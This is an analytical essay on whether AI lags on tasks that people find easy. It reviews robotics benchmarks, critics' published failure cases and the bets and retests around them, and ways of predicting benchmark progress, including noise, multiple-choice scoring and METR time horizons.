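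RoboCasa365 tests robots on 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. In July, *CheckVLA* (2026) reported an average success rate of 36.1%, narrowly the best among the systems it compared. In October, *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) raised the success rate from 18% to 49% on 20 multi-step tasks that require a robot to move around as well as handle objects. On two tasks with a real robot, the improved system succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the simpler version in 5 of 20.

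Robots do much better on single steps. *HarnessPAI* (2026) reached 92.2% on basic kitchen skills in a RoboCasa test. If a chore needed nine such steps and each succeeded independently at that rate, the robot would finish the chore about 48% of the time (0.922⁹). The match with 49% is a coincidence, since these are different systems, but the calculation shows how a robot can be fairly good at every step and still fail at half its chores.

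Robots may also lag because of their bodies, which would make dexterity a poor example of a cognitive lag. Lee thinks current hands are far from good enough, while Cotra suspects that the robots' "brains" are the bigger problem. The simulated kitchens give Cotra's view some support, because the training data for RoboCasa365 include 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks, so the simulated robot can evidently do those tasks when a person controls it. But real hands also need a sense of touch and have to survive years of use, and the simulation tests neither well.

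### Whether easy and hard are really reversed

Anyone can support or attack the paradox by choosing suitable tasks, including the five above. Narayanan's main criticism is that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay attention to tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as playing football, because they know a solution is possible. They also like tasks where AI helps people most, such as searching the web. They rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

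Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI, so the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is zero. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, but only 10 that are easy for both and 10 that are hard for both, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is −0.82. The paradox would then look like a strong law even though it had no predictive value. Whether a task counts as easy for AI also depends on which AI is tested. Narayanan gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that is easy for both, but GPT-4 reportedly could not play it perfectly, although an ordinary program can.

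Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to a test. One of them, *OSWorld 2.0*, sorts long computer tasks by how much time they would take a person. It found that 76.3% of tasks over two hours were hard for AI agents, compared with 44.4% of those under 30 minutes. Tasks that take people longer therefore tended to be harder for the agents too, which is the opposite of the reversal Moravec's paradox describes. But only 11.1% of the tasks under 30 minutes were easy for the agents, partly because of the perception and interaction they required. The results fit a milder view in *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

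The other test, *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026), used puzzles and measured difficulty by how long people took and how much text models produced while reasoning. Within a family of puzzles, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models too, with average correlations between 0.59 and 0.72, but across all the puzzles the correlation was negative. Arithmetic was the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while mazes were the hardest for models and easier than average for people.

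That pattern supports forecasts about families of tasks more than forecasts about individual puzzles. Knowing that people find mazes easy and arithmetic hard would have helped a forecaster rank the two families, but within each family, the puzzles people found easiest were usually easier for models too. The researchers chose only a few families, however, so Narayanan's objection still applies to any general law.

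### Training data and checkable answers as rival explanations

Narayanan suggests that AI's limits in reasoning may have nothing to do with biology. A program can play millions of chess games and immediately learn who won each, but it can't write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on which are good. In medicine, AI may also be limited by gaps in human knowledge. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan adds that some skills require data from real organisations, where collecting it is slow and mistakes are expensive.

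Erdil agrees that data matter and includes their supply in the forecast. The dispute is over how much knowing evolutionary history improves a forecast once the forecaster knows how much data and feedback developers can get. The table applies each idea separately.

| Task | Differences between people | Supply of data | Checkable answers | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Early | Early | Early | Early |
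| Fluent conversation | Late | Early | Late | Early |
| Running on a clear track | Late | Early, if simulation can supply the practice | Early | Faster than the human record in 2026 |
| Doing the laundry | Late | Late | Unclear | Still unreliable in 2026 |
| Managing a company | Early | Late | Late | No clear result yet |

All three explanations predict the result for programming, so it can't help us choose between them. Data supply best explains the other tasks that have a result, but some of that success may be hindsight, because it is easy to call a task rich in data after AI has learned it. For example, nobody had made much of the amount of conversation on the internet until language models learned from it.

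*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) avoids some of this problem by using language models to score 19,000 work tasks on four qualities, including how much workers differ and how much training data exists. Schaal then compared the scores with earlier indices, one of which estimates whether GPT-4 could halve the time a task takes. With the other indices held constant, a one-point rise on the GPT-4 index went with a rise of 0.74 in the data score but only 0.18 in the score for differences between workers. This supports the idea that data supply explains where language models help now. It is weak evidence about future lags, because language models assigned the scores and may have drawn on what they had read about AI's strengths.

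The explanations may also partly overlap. People write down their reasoning because they do it consciously and need to teach it, but hardly anyone records how hard to grip an egg. If evolution made such skills automatic, that would also help explain why training text rarely describes them. Rodney Brooks, another roboticist, argues that the shortage extends beyond text, because engineers lack sensors that could record what a human hand feels.

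The explanations differ most in how long a lag should last. If people owe their dexterity to algorithms that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find, more recordings may help only slowly. If the problem is a shortage of data, the lag could shrink quickly once companies collect enough or get better at transfer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that folded laundry although the developers had no data of that robot doing so, and calls such results the "first signs" of a model recombining skills to solve new problems. Other robots in the training data had folded laundry, so this is transfer between robots more than the discovery of a new skill.

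Companies are already selling such work. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company's cleaning service. Another business, which works with Physical Intelligence, folds clothes for customers in laundromats and homes, and still tracks how often its remote specialists have to step in. If interventions quickly become rarer as the robots handle more clothes, a shortage of data was probably the main problem. If their frequency levels off well above zero despite plenty of recordings, the robots may need better hands or better algorithms, and dexterity could lag for much longer.

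## What became of the failures that critics named

It will take years to find out whether dexterity lags. Claims about language models and image generators are easier to check, because critics have long published easy tasks that these systems failed and presented the failures as signs of a lasting limit. In the scores below, a system passes if it gets all or nearly all of the test right, reaches the human score, or meets terms the parties agreed on beforehand.

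### The prompts that defeated GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published sentences that OpenAI's GPT-2 had completed badly, including one in which two trophies plus another made five. He concluded that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". That August, he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead" to continue a story in which a person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it.

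In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried 15 of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. According to *My Bet*, in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten, the model got five to seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the GPT-3 prompts. In March 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 answered all 15 correctly.

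Some of the original failures may not have been real failures. Both GPT-2 and the newer GPT-3 completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess. When he asked about a Trenton native's first language instead, the model answered "English".

Alexander's test was also biased, as Davis noticed, because Alexander retried only prompts that the older models had failed. He could therefore find improvements but not new mistakes. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a prompt correctly each time it tries. If someone retries only its failures, about 60% of the new answers should be correct even if the model hasn't changed. Marcus reported in his reply to Alexander, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, that Davis had tried the full set of GPT-3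 prompts on the newer version and found a more modest improvement, with some answers getting worse. Chance probably doesn't explain GPT-4's result, though, because a model with a 60% success rate would get all 15 prompts right only about once in 2,000 attempts.

A patch is harder to rule out, because OpenAI keeps its training data secret. One reader suspected that the company had trained GPT-4 on Marcus's questions. Another replied that the articles online mostly paired the prompts with GPT-3's bad answers, which wouldn't obviously teach a model the good ones. GPT-4 did just as well when the tester reworded a couple of the prompts, and Alexander had made a similar check on each of his prompts in 2022. So the improvement more likely came from better models than from a patch.

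Marcus said that the individual prompts were never the point. He and Davis had named six kinds of problem: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. He offered to bet that, with a day's unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would still find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned the bet down because he expected Marcus and Davis to find those failures. He predicted that the next version would fix particular minor problems. Both could be right, because Alexander's forecast was about specific problems and Marcus's was about whole classes of them.

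### Two tests of common sense

In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the podcaster Lex Fridman an example of something he thought no model could learn from text, which was that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. He said that no text explained this and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By early 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could correctly answer a question about what happens to the object. GPT-3.5 is the better test of the claim because it learned from text alone. People tried the question informally, so this result is less certain than the others, but a single correct answer to a reworded version is enough to cast doubt on "never". The result is little evidence about LeCun's broader view that AI needs to learn from the physical world to act in it.

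Hector Levesque, Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed Winograd schemas in 2012 as a test of whether a machine understands what it reads. Each schema asks what a pronoun refers to, and changing a word changes the answer. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. The designers tried to choose sentences that a machine could not solve by knowing which words usually occur together.

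In 2019, language models given extra training on similar questions answered about 90% of the standard set correctly, close to the human score. Davis and Marcus later co-wrote a paper in which they acknowledged that the challenge had been defeated and discussed how much such a test can show about intelligence. The test lasted about seven years, longer than any other considered here, but for most of that time there were no large language models to try on it.

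### Alexander's bet on pictures

Alexander's 2022 post was also about DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator that often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected such problems to go away within a few months. A reader called Vitor replied that the problems arose because DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving them seemed "AI-complete".

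They bet $100 on five prompts, including the fox and a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth. On 1 June 2025, the best available system would draw ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was correct in every detail. These terms test whether a system can draw the scenes at all, rather than how reliably it draws them. If a system drew each scene correctly only one time in five, Alexander would still win about 99% of the time.

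| Date | System | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; the bet's judge agreed that he had won |

Alexander (2025) writes in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he declared victory too early, in September 2022. He thought Imagen had passed three prompts, but graders at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, accepted only one. They objected, for instance, that a basketball was more orange than red. Grading still depended partly on judgement with Imagen 3, which received four passes in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* but three from Alexander.

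Alexander was right about the outcome but expected it too soon. He had also expected the next DALL-E to solve the problems by being much bigger and "otherwise basically no different", but DALL-E 3 passed only two of the five prompts. GPT-4o, which passed all five, generates pictures itself instead of sending a description to a separate image generator, so a change of design probably helped. Forecasters on the site Metaculus were also too optimistic. They collectively gave a 90% chance that an image model would meet the bet's terms in 2023, and none did.

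In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but not that AI had mastered composition. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure by combining a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key in one picture.

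Davis measured the change more carefully, although he used only a small set of unusual objects and body parts. He gave ChatGPT three chances at each picture and described its mistakes after each failed attempt. In November 2024, it got 11 pictures wrong on all three attempts. He repeated the test in July 2025 and found ChatGPT "very substantially improved", with some room left for improvement (*Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, 2025).

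Marcus said that it took him less than an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager would notice, and he predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. One kind that he showed in 2025, mislabelling the parts of objects in pictures, has lasted so far. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, from April 2026, he examined a bicycle diagram made by a new OpenAI image model and found a brake labelled as part of the frame and a spoke label whose line pointed at empty space. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reported a badly labelled map that August.

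### Planning tests and SimpleBench

Vitor and LeCun thought language models lacked a model of the world. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued that language models couldn't plan by themselves. From 2022, his group tested them on Blocksworld, where the task is to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved only about a third of the problems. In September 2024, o1-preview solved nearly 98%, so training in reasoning seems to have caused the improvement. But when the group replaced the ordinary words in the problems with arbitrary ones and left the logic unchanged, o1-preview solved only about half.

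In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed on longer versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, even when told the procedure. Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took the results as support for his argument, made since 1998, that neural networks generalise within the range of their training examples but tend to fail outside it. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take at least 1,023, and few adults could write out that many without a mistake. The scores below leave this failure out because the task isn't easy.

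The questions in SimpleBench are closer to everyday life. In one, Stephen puts a tomato, a potato and a carrot on a plate, turns the plate upside down several times, and counts the vegetables that remain on top. The answer is zero because they have all fallen off, but the leading models of 2024 tended to dwell on whether a tomato is a vegetable. The test's creator, Philip of the YouTube channel AI Explained, reported the first results in a Big Think article. The best model scored 27%, while a handful of people averaged 92%. He explained the gap by writing that "Language models model language, not reality", but he thought models that could check their own reasoning might do noticeably better.

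Epoch AI gives the size of the test as 213 questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Models have improved quickly since 2024:

| Model | Score | Date of result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 2024 |
| o1-preview | 41.7% | 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | November 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% | June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | Second half of 2026 |

The figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from SimpleBench's own leaderboard, the one for Claude Fable 5 from Doroshenko, writing in a newsletter, and the latest from the website Tabbit. The human baseline is 83.7%, and SimpleBench's developers have crossed out their statement that people outperform every model.

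Developers are less likely to have patched their models for these questions than for Marcus's prompts, because Philip kept most of the questions private. The human baseline is weaker evidence because it comes from nine people, who answered only some of the questions, and it is well below the first group's 92%. If the first group better represents what a careful adult can do, Claude Fable 5.1 was still about five points below the human score. Developers have released stronger models since.

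### Whether success on a published failure counts

A model's success on a critic's example is hard to interpret if developers may have trained the model on it. Kaj Sotala's April 2025 post, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, describes about a dozen kinds of failure. Sotala argued that they were strong evidence that current methods would not produce general intelligence without some new breakthrough, but that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" of the opposite, because a developer could easily train a model to do any of them. Sotala was worried that models still failed at these tasks after all the training they had already received.

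If failing a test is evidence for a claim, passing it must be evidence against the claim, but that evidence can be much weaker once a critic has published the test, because developers can train models to pass it. Suppose a model that lacks some general ability solves 40% of new easy puzzles, and a model that has the ability solves 80%. Solving a new puzzle then halves the odds that the ability is missing, since 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Now suppose the puzzle is famous, and there is a 90% chance that developers have trained the model to solve it. A model without the ability succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, and a model with it succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. Success then lowers the odds by only about 4%. "Zero" is a slight exaggeration, but Sotala's position is reasonable whenever developers are that likely to have trained the model on the puzzle.

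A patch can't explain what happened to the post's first example, a puzzle on a three-by-three grid with six named pieces and three empty squares. The task is to reach a target arrangement in as few moves as possible, and each move slides one piece into an empty square beside it. The minimum is 15 moves, because the distances between the pieces' starting squares and their targets add up to 15 and a solution of that length exists. Any detour adds an even number of moves, so GPT-4.5's answer of 30 can't be the length of any legal solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made pieces disappear and return. But when Sotala first asked it how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable procedure and then wrote a program that found a 15-move solution.

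Within days, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and readers found that both could solve the puzzle. Another reader got the right answer from o1, which had come out months before the post. OpenAI could not have trained any of these models on Sotala's example. At least two of them wrote a program that searched through the possible positions, and Sotala agreed that any method that gave the right result should count. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the same method but didn't run it, and answered 23. The correct answers were evidence, though from only one puzzle, that reasoning models could identify when a puzzle needed a search.

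Sotala did change position, but mainly because of an argument. In the post, Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture. In the comments, Sotala lowered that to at most 30% after realising that a model could learn general habits, such as checking whether it had contradicted anything earlier. Sotala had also written in the post that it would count against the thesis if larger models again got better at generalising as quickly as they once had. So evidence could change Sotala's overall view, although Sotala excluded evidence from the listed examples.

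The view becomes untestable when a critic moves from the listed tasks to "other important tasks" without saying which ones, how often models will fail them, or by when. Any new mistake then supports the claim, and no success counts against it. One reader warned Sotala that many past predictions about the limits of language models had failed. Sotala replied that people had been wrong just as regularly when they predicted that the next model would stop making such mistakes. Both descriptions are fair, because the first is about forecasts for specific tasks and the second is about failures that no one had specified. A critic can avoid the problem as Philip did, by keeping new questions private and publishing each new model's scores.

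### How many of the failures are gone

The table shows the results of nine tests. The last column gives the most likely explanation for each success, because developers rarely publish enough detail to confirm it.

| Test and who named it | When | The claimed limit | When a system passed | What probably did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern) | 2012 | Passing requires common sense | 2019 | Larger models and practice on similar questions |
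| GPT-2 prompts (Marcus) | January 2020 | Text prediction doesn't lead to understanding | March 2023 | Larger models and better training |
| GPT-3 prompts (Marcus and Davis) | August 2020 | GPT-3 has a poor grasp of the world | March 2023 | Larger models and better training |
| Object on a moving table (LeCun) | January 2022 | Text can't teach this | By early 2023 | Larger models and better training |
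| Blocksworld (Kambhampati) | 2022 | Language models can't plan by themselves | September 2024 | Training in reasoning |
| Five pictures (Vitor) | June 2022 | Composition needs a model of the world | June 2025 | A new kind of image generator |
| SimpleBench (Philip) | 2024 | Models capture language, not reality | Second half of 2026 | Training in reasoning and stronger models |
| Sliding puzzle (Sotala) | April 2025 | Models can't handle new problems | April 2025 | Reasoning and running code |
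| Labels on parts of pictures (Marcus) | 2025 | Models don't grasp how parts form wholes | Not by August 2026 | None yet |

Systems have passed eight of the nine. The median time to pass those eight was about two and a half years, and including the ninth, the labels, would hardly change it, however long they take. None of the eight successes clearly came from a patch, although a patch could have contributed to any that used published questions.

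We can't use these figures to estimate how long a typical failure lasts, because these well-known failures are not a random sample. Critics chose tasks that models did especially badly on, which should make the times longer, but developers could see the tasks, which should make them shorter. People are also more likely to retest a failure if the retest is quick. Readers of Sotala's post mostly tried the sliding puzzle and tic-tac-toe, which several 2025 reasoning models played well. Hardly anyone seems to have retested its examples from fiction, such as a story in which a character leaves an object in a closet and later touches it in her pocket. If we added ten such failures to the nine and half of them had been solved, the share solved would fall to 68%.

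### Item forecasts that failed and classes that held

A prediction from these examples that models would still fail the same questions in late 2026 would have been wrong in eight of nine cases. Predictions about classes of tasks have a better record, though it depends on how the critic defined the class.

The weakness in practical reasoning that Marcus and Davis named has been fairly persistent. In July 2026, more than three years after GPT-4 answered all their prompts, models asked about having new tyres fitted to a car still chose to walk there about half the time. Sotala suspected a weakness in spatial reasoning, and Marcus pointed to the parts of objects in pictures. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in their test of easy questions, so the difficulty with pictures has also lasted, at least in a broad sense. The evidence for a lasting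 weakness with pronouns is weaker. A reader of Sotala's post noted that Gemini 2.5 Pro still made occasional puzzling mistakes on Winograd schemas in 2025, but models mostly pass that test, so the mistakes are a problem of reliability.

LeCun claimed that text could not teach a model basic facts about how objects move, but models have learned many such facts from text. Kambhampati's claim about planning proved wrong for ordinary Blocksworld problems but held up better for versions in which his group disguised the words.

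This comparison favors broad classes, because a class like "physical reasoning" covers so many tasks that some failures would probably remain even if models had improved at nearly all of them. One reader of the GPT-4 test therefore argued that if a class of problems will stay hard, it should be possible to build a benchmark that models struggle with year after year. SimpleBench was an attempt at this, and models struggled with it for about two years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now master within months tests that their designers expected to remain challenging for years. The classes that have stayed hard are mostly ones that had no fixed test when critics named them.

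Practical reasoning and visual perception have stayed weak for years while models improved at other things, which is what we would expect at this stage if these abilities were going to lag. But either weakness could still disappear before AI reaches the human level on most tasks, so we can't yet say that either ability lags.

### The opposite mistake, in mathematics

Forecasters have also overestimated how long AI would take to master tasks that people find very hard. In the 2023 dialogue with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Erdil suggested that AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, in about five years. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard 20 months later, in July 2025. Erdil's forecast was about three times as long as it took, even though the contest was well defined and had a long history of scores.

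AI agents could do programming tasks of an hour or more before they could book flights and shop for simple goods. Looking back around the end of 2024, Cotra recalled expecting the opposite order. Benchmarks that Cotra had expected to last two or three years looked likely to last between a year and 18 months, but agents were still no use for Cotra's own errands. A forecaster who assumes that AI will learn easy things first can therefore be too optimistic about errands and too pessimistic about mathematics.

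Erdil observed in 2025 that no model had come up with an interesting new mathematical definition, but he did not predict that none would. His remark came before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues also mention OpenAI's computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. These results make it hard to argue that models do well in mathematics mainly because they remember obscure facts.

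The proofs don't directly settle the point about definitions. A 17-million-line proof has to define many objects, but most definitions in a long proof are only conveniences, and Alpöge may have supplied some of the important ones. Mathematicians usually call a definition interesting when it helps with problems other than the one it was made for. We will learn whether any of Claude's definitions do that only as other people try to use them.

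## Whether past scores predict later scores

Benchmarks cover many tasks that no critic singled out, so they are a better guide than famous failures to how performance usually changes on tasks that models do badly. If later models also score worst on the tasks where an earlier model scored worst, forecasters can use today's scores to predict which tasks will lag.

In an early test, Alyssa Vance's *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022) found that how much a task improved from one model size to the next barely predicted how much it improved at the following step. Vance used Google's published benchmark scores for PaLM, a language model that came in three sizes. Across tasks, the gains from 8 to 62 billion parameters explained only 4% of the variation in the gains from 62 to 540 billion (R² = 0.04). Vance had expected some tasks to be easy for models and improve quickly at each step,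 and others to be hard and improve slowly.

Vance found much the same with DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla. Vance suggested that progress on a task may resemble a stock market index, which rises over the years although nobody can predict each movement. If so, slow progress on a task would give forecasters no reason to expect slow progress to continue.

### How noise can hide steady progress

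The test has a flaw that makes progress look less predictable than it is. Both gains depend on the 62-billion-parameter model's score. If that score is too high on a task by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small by the same amount. This lowers the correlation between the two gains, even if underlying progress is steady.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. For each task, let t₁ and t₂ be the true gains, and let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the luck in the three models' scores. The measured gains are

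t₁ + e₂ − e₁ and t₂ + e₃ − e₂.

Suppose the true gains are perfectly correlated across tasks and each has variance V, while the luck in each score is independent and has variance N. The middle model's luck, e₂, raises one gain and lowers the other, so the covariance of the measured gains is V − N. Each measured gain has variance V + 2N. Therefore

correlation = (V − N)/(V + 2N).

If N is half of V, the correlation is 0.25 and R² is about 0.06. A perfect relationship would look almost like none.

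Noise of that size is plausible. Many of the tasks in MMLU, an exam-style test that Vance also used, have only about 100 questions. If a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so N is 25. If the true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 7 points, V is 49. Some of the noise may cancel out because all the models answer the same questions, but retraining a model would also change its scores a little.

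Several readers blamed noise for the result. Vance replied that very noisy scores should produce a negative correlation, not zero, and thought it unlikely that real progress and noise would cancel exactly every time. The first point is correct, since the formula gives −0.5 when true gains don't vary, and Vance did find a negative correlation among the smallest Gopher models. But the cancellation doesn't have to be exact. R² is 0.04 or less whenever N is between about 0.57 and 2 times V, so very different amounts of noise would all look like no relationship.

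Vance's test could easily have missed a close relation between the true gains, but this doesn't show that there was one. A better test would measure the second gain on new questions of the same kind. The middle model would then have two separate scores, and luck in one would not affect the other. With N at half of V, the expected correlation would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

### Why levels matter more than gains

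Current scores might show which tasks will lag even if nobody could predict how much each score will improve. The time models take to reach the human level on a task depends on their current score as well as on how fast they improve. In this made-up example, scores on three tasks follow the same S-shaped curve, but models are further along it on some tasks than on others.

| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
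|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 95% | 100% | 45 points | 5 points |
| B | 5% | 50% | 95% | 45 points | 45 points |
| C | 0% | 5% | 50% | 5 points | 45 points |

The correlation between the two gains is −0.5, so extrapolating them would give poor forecasts. But the order of the tasks never changes, and the small model's scores were enough to predict that task C would come last.

Some of Vance's readers suggested that S-shaped curves explained the result. Vance converted Gopher's scores to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, which largely removes the flattening near 0% and 100%. The correlation was still zero, so the curves are probably not the whole explanation. However, the conversion does not fix the problem of the shared middle score.

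Differences between tasks' scores can last through many models even when gains are random. Suppose scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, each new model adds an unpredictable gain to each task with a standard deviation of 7 points, and luck shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between one model's scores and the next model's would be about 0.89, and after ten models it would still be about 0.64. These numbers are only illustrative, because real scores can't rise above 100% and a new training method might change them more than ten ordinary steps would.

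A reader tried to predict the largest model's MMLU scores from three smaller models' scores, but the predictions explained only 8% of the variation. The smaller models scored at about chance, however, so their scores reflected little besides luck. A score near chance shows that a task is behind, but not how far behind. This result supports Erdil's rule that extrapolation works better once AI has some minimal competence at a task.

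### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

As developers use more computing power to train a model, its error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its accuracy on multiple-choice tests changes much less regularly. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) investigates where the regularity disappears, using five model families and twelve benchmarks.

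A tester usually starts with the probability the model gives to the correct answer as a continuation of the question. The tester then discards every continuation that isn't one of the listed choices, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and marks the model correct if the correct choice has the highest probability.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured, for each question, how closely the score at each stage of grading correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. When they restricted the model to the listed choices, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. The correlation weakened further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

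The trouble comes from the wrong answers. If a model gives the correct choice a probability of 40% and each of three wrong choices 20%, it gets the question right. If it gives one wrong choice the whole 60%, it gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, a forecaster has to predict both the correct answer's probability and how the rest will be divided. Larger models often give more probability to the correct choice and to the wrong choices, so a question can go from right to wrong and back again, as in this imaginary case:

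| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct choice | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong choice | 1% | 15% | 30% |
| Result | Right | Wrong | Right |

A forecaster who saw only the last row might think that the medium model had lost a skill, even though the probability of the correct choice rose at each step. Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily fix this, because when probability shifts between two wrong answers, the result on one question can change without an opposite change on another to cancel it out.

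The models in the experiment had at most 13 billion parameters and chose answers without first reasoning in text, so the mechanism may matter less for the leading models of 2026. But the experiment shows that a right-or-wrong score can leave out information useful for forecasting. Testers who can read a model's probabilities can see whether it is getting closer to the correct answer before its accuracy changes.

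### New tasks, or the same tasks more often

An average score can also rise in two ways. Suppose it goes from 40% to 60% on 100 tasks. The new model may always solve 20 tasks that the old one never solved. Or both models may be able to solve the same 80 tasks, with the old one succeeding on half of its attempts and the new one on three quarters. A forecaster would want to know which tasks models will solve next in the first case, and how quickly they will make fewer errors on tasks they can already sometimes solve in the second.

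*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two kinds of progress. The researchers, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave the models repeated attempts at tasks in programming, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper also uses results from ten models on cybersecurity tasks.

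A task counted as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts, which rules out most lucky successes. Consistency was how often the model succeeded on the tasks within its reach. Newer models could reach more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed, and they were more consistent on every benchmark except the medical one. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, the estimated gain in consistency was about three times the gain in reach.

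The paper reports that the tasks newer models were first to solve tended to be harder. This finding is partly circular, because the paper defines a task's difficulty by how often the models solved it, and a task that only the newest model can solve is hard by that definition.

Most of these tasks are hard for people, and a model could submit many answers within one attempt, and only the best one counted. The results are therefore better evidence of what models can do when they can submit many answers than of how often they answer an easy question correctly the first time.

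Scores from different years can also be hard to compare because they depend on how many tokens testers let models process. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. If testers raise the limit over time, part of an apparent trend comes from the higher limit, but if they keep it fixed, they may underestimate what newer models can do.

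### How METR compares whole domains

Averaging scores across many tasks in one domain, such as programming, reduces the effect of luck on any single task. But comparing domains requires a common scale, because 60% on a mathematics test and 60% on a test of using websites may mean very different things. METR uses the time that skilled people need to complete each task.

It starts with tasks of many lengths and records or estimates how long a skilled person takes on each. It then has a model attempt them and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

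log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t).

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success. METR's average β on its own tasks, which are mostly in software and research, was about 0.6. A model with a one-hour horizon should then complete about 35% of two-hour tasks and 86% of 7.5-minute tasks.

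METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to nine existing benchmarks.

| Domain | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, science questions and mathematics contests | About 50 to 200 minutes, some longer | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer or websites | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

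METR put computer use about two years behind the first group. None of the trends clearly levelled off, so computer use was improving, but it wasn't obviously catching up.

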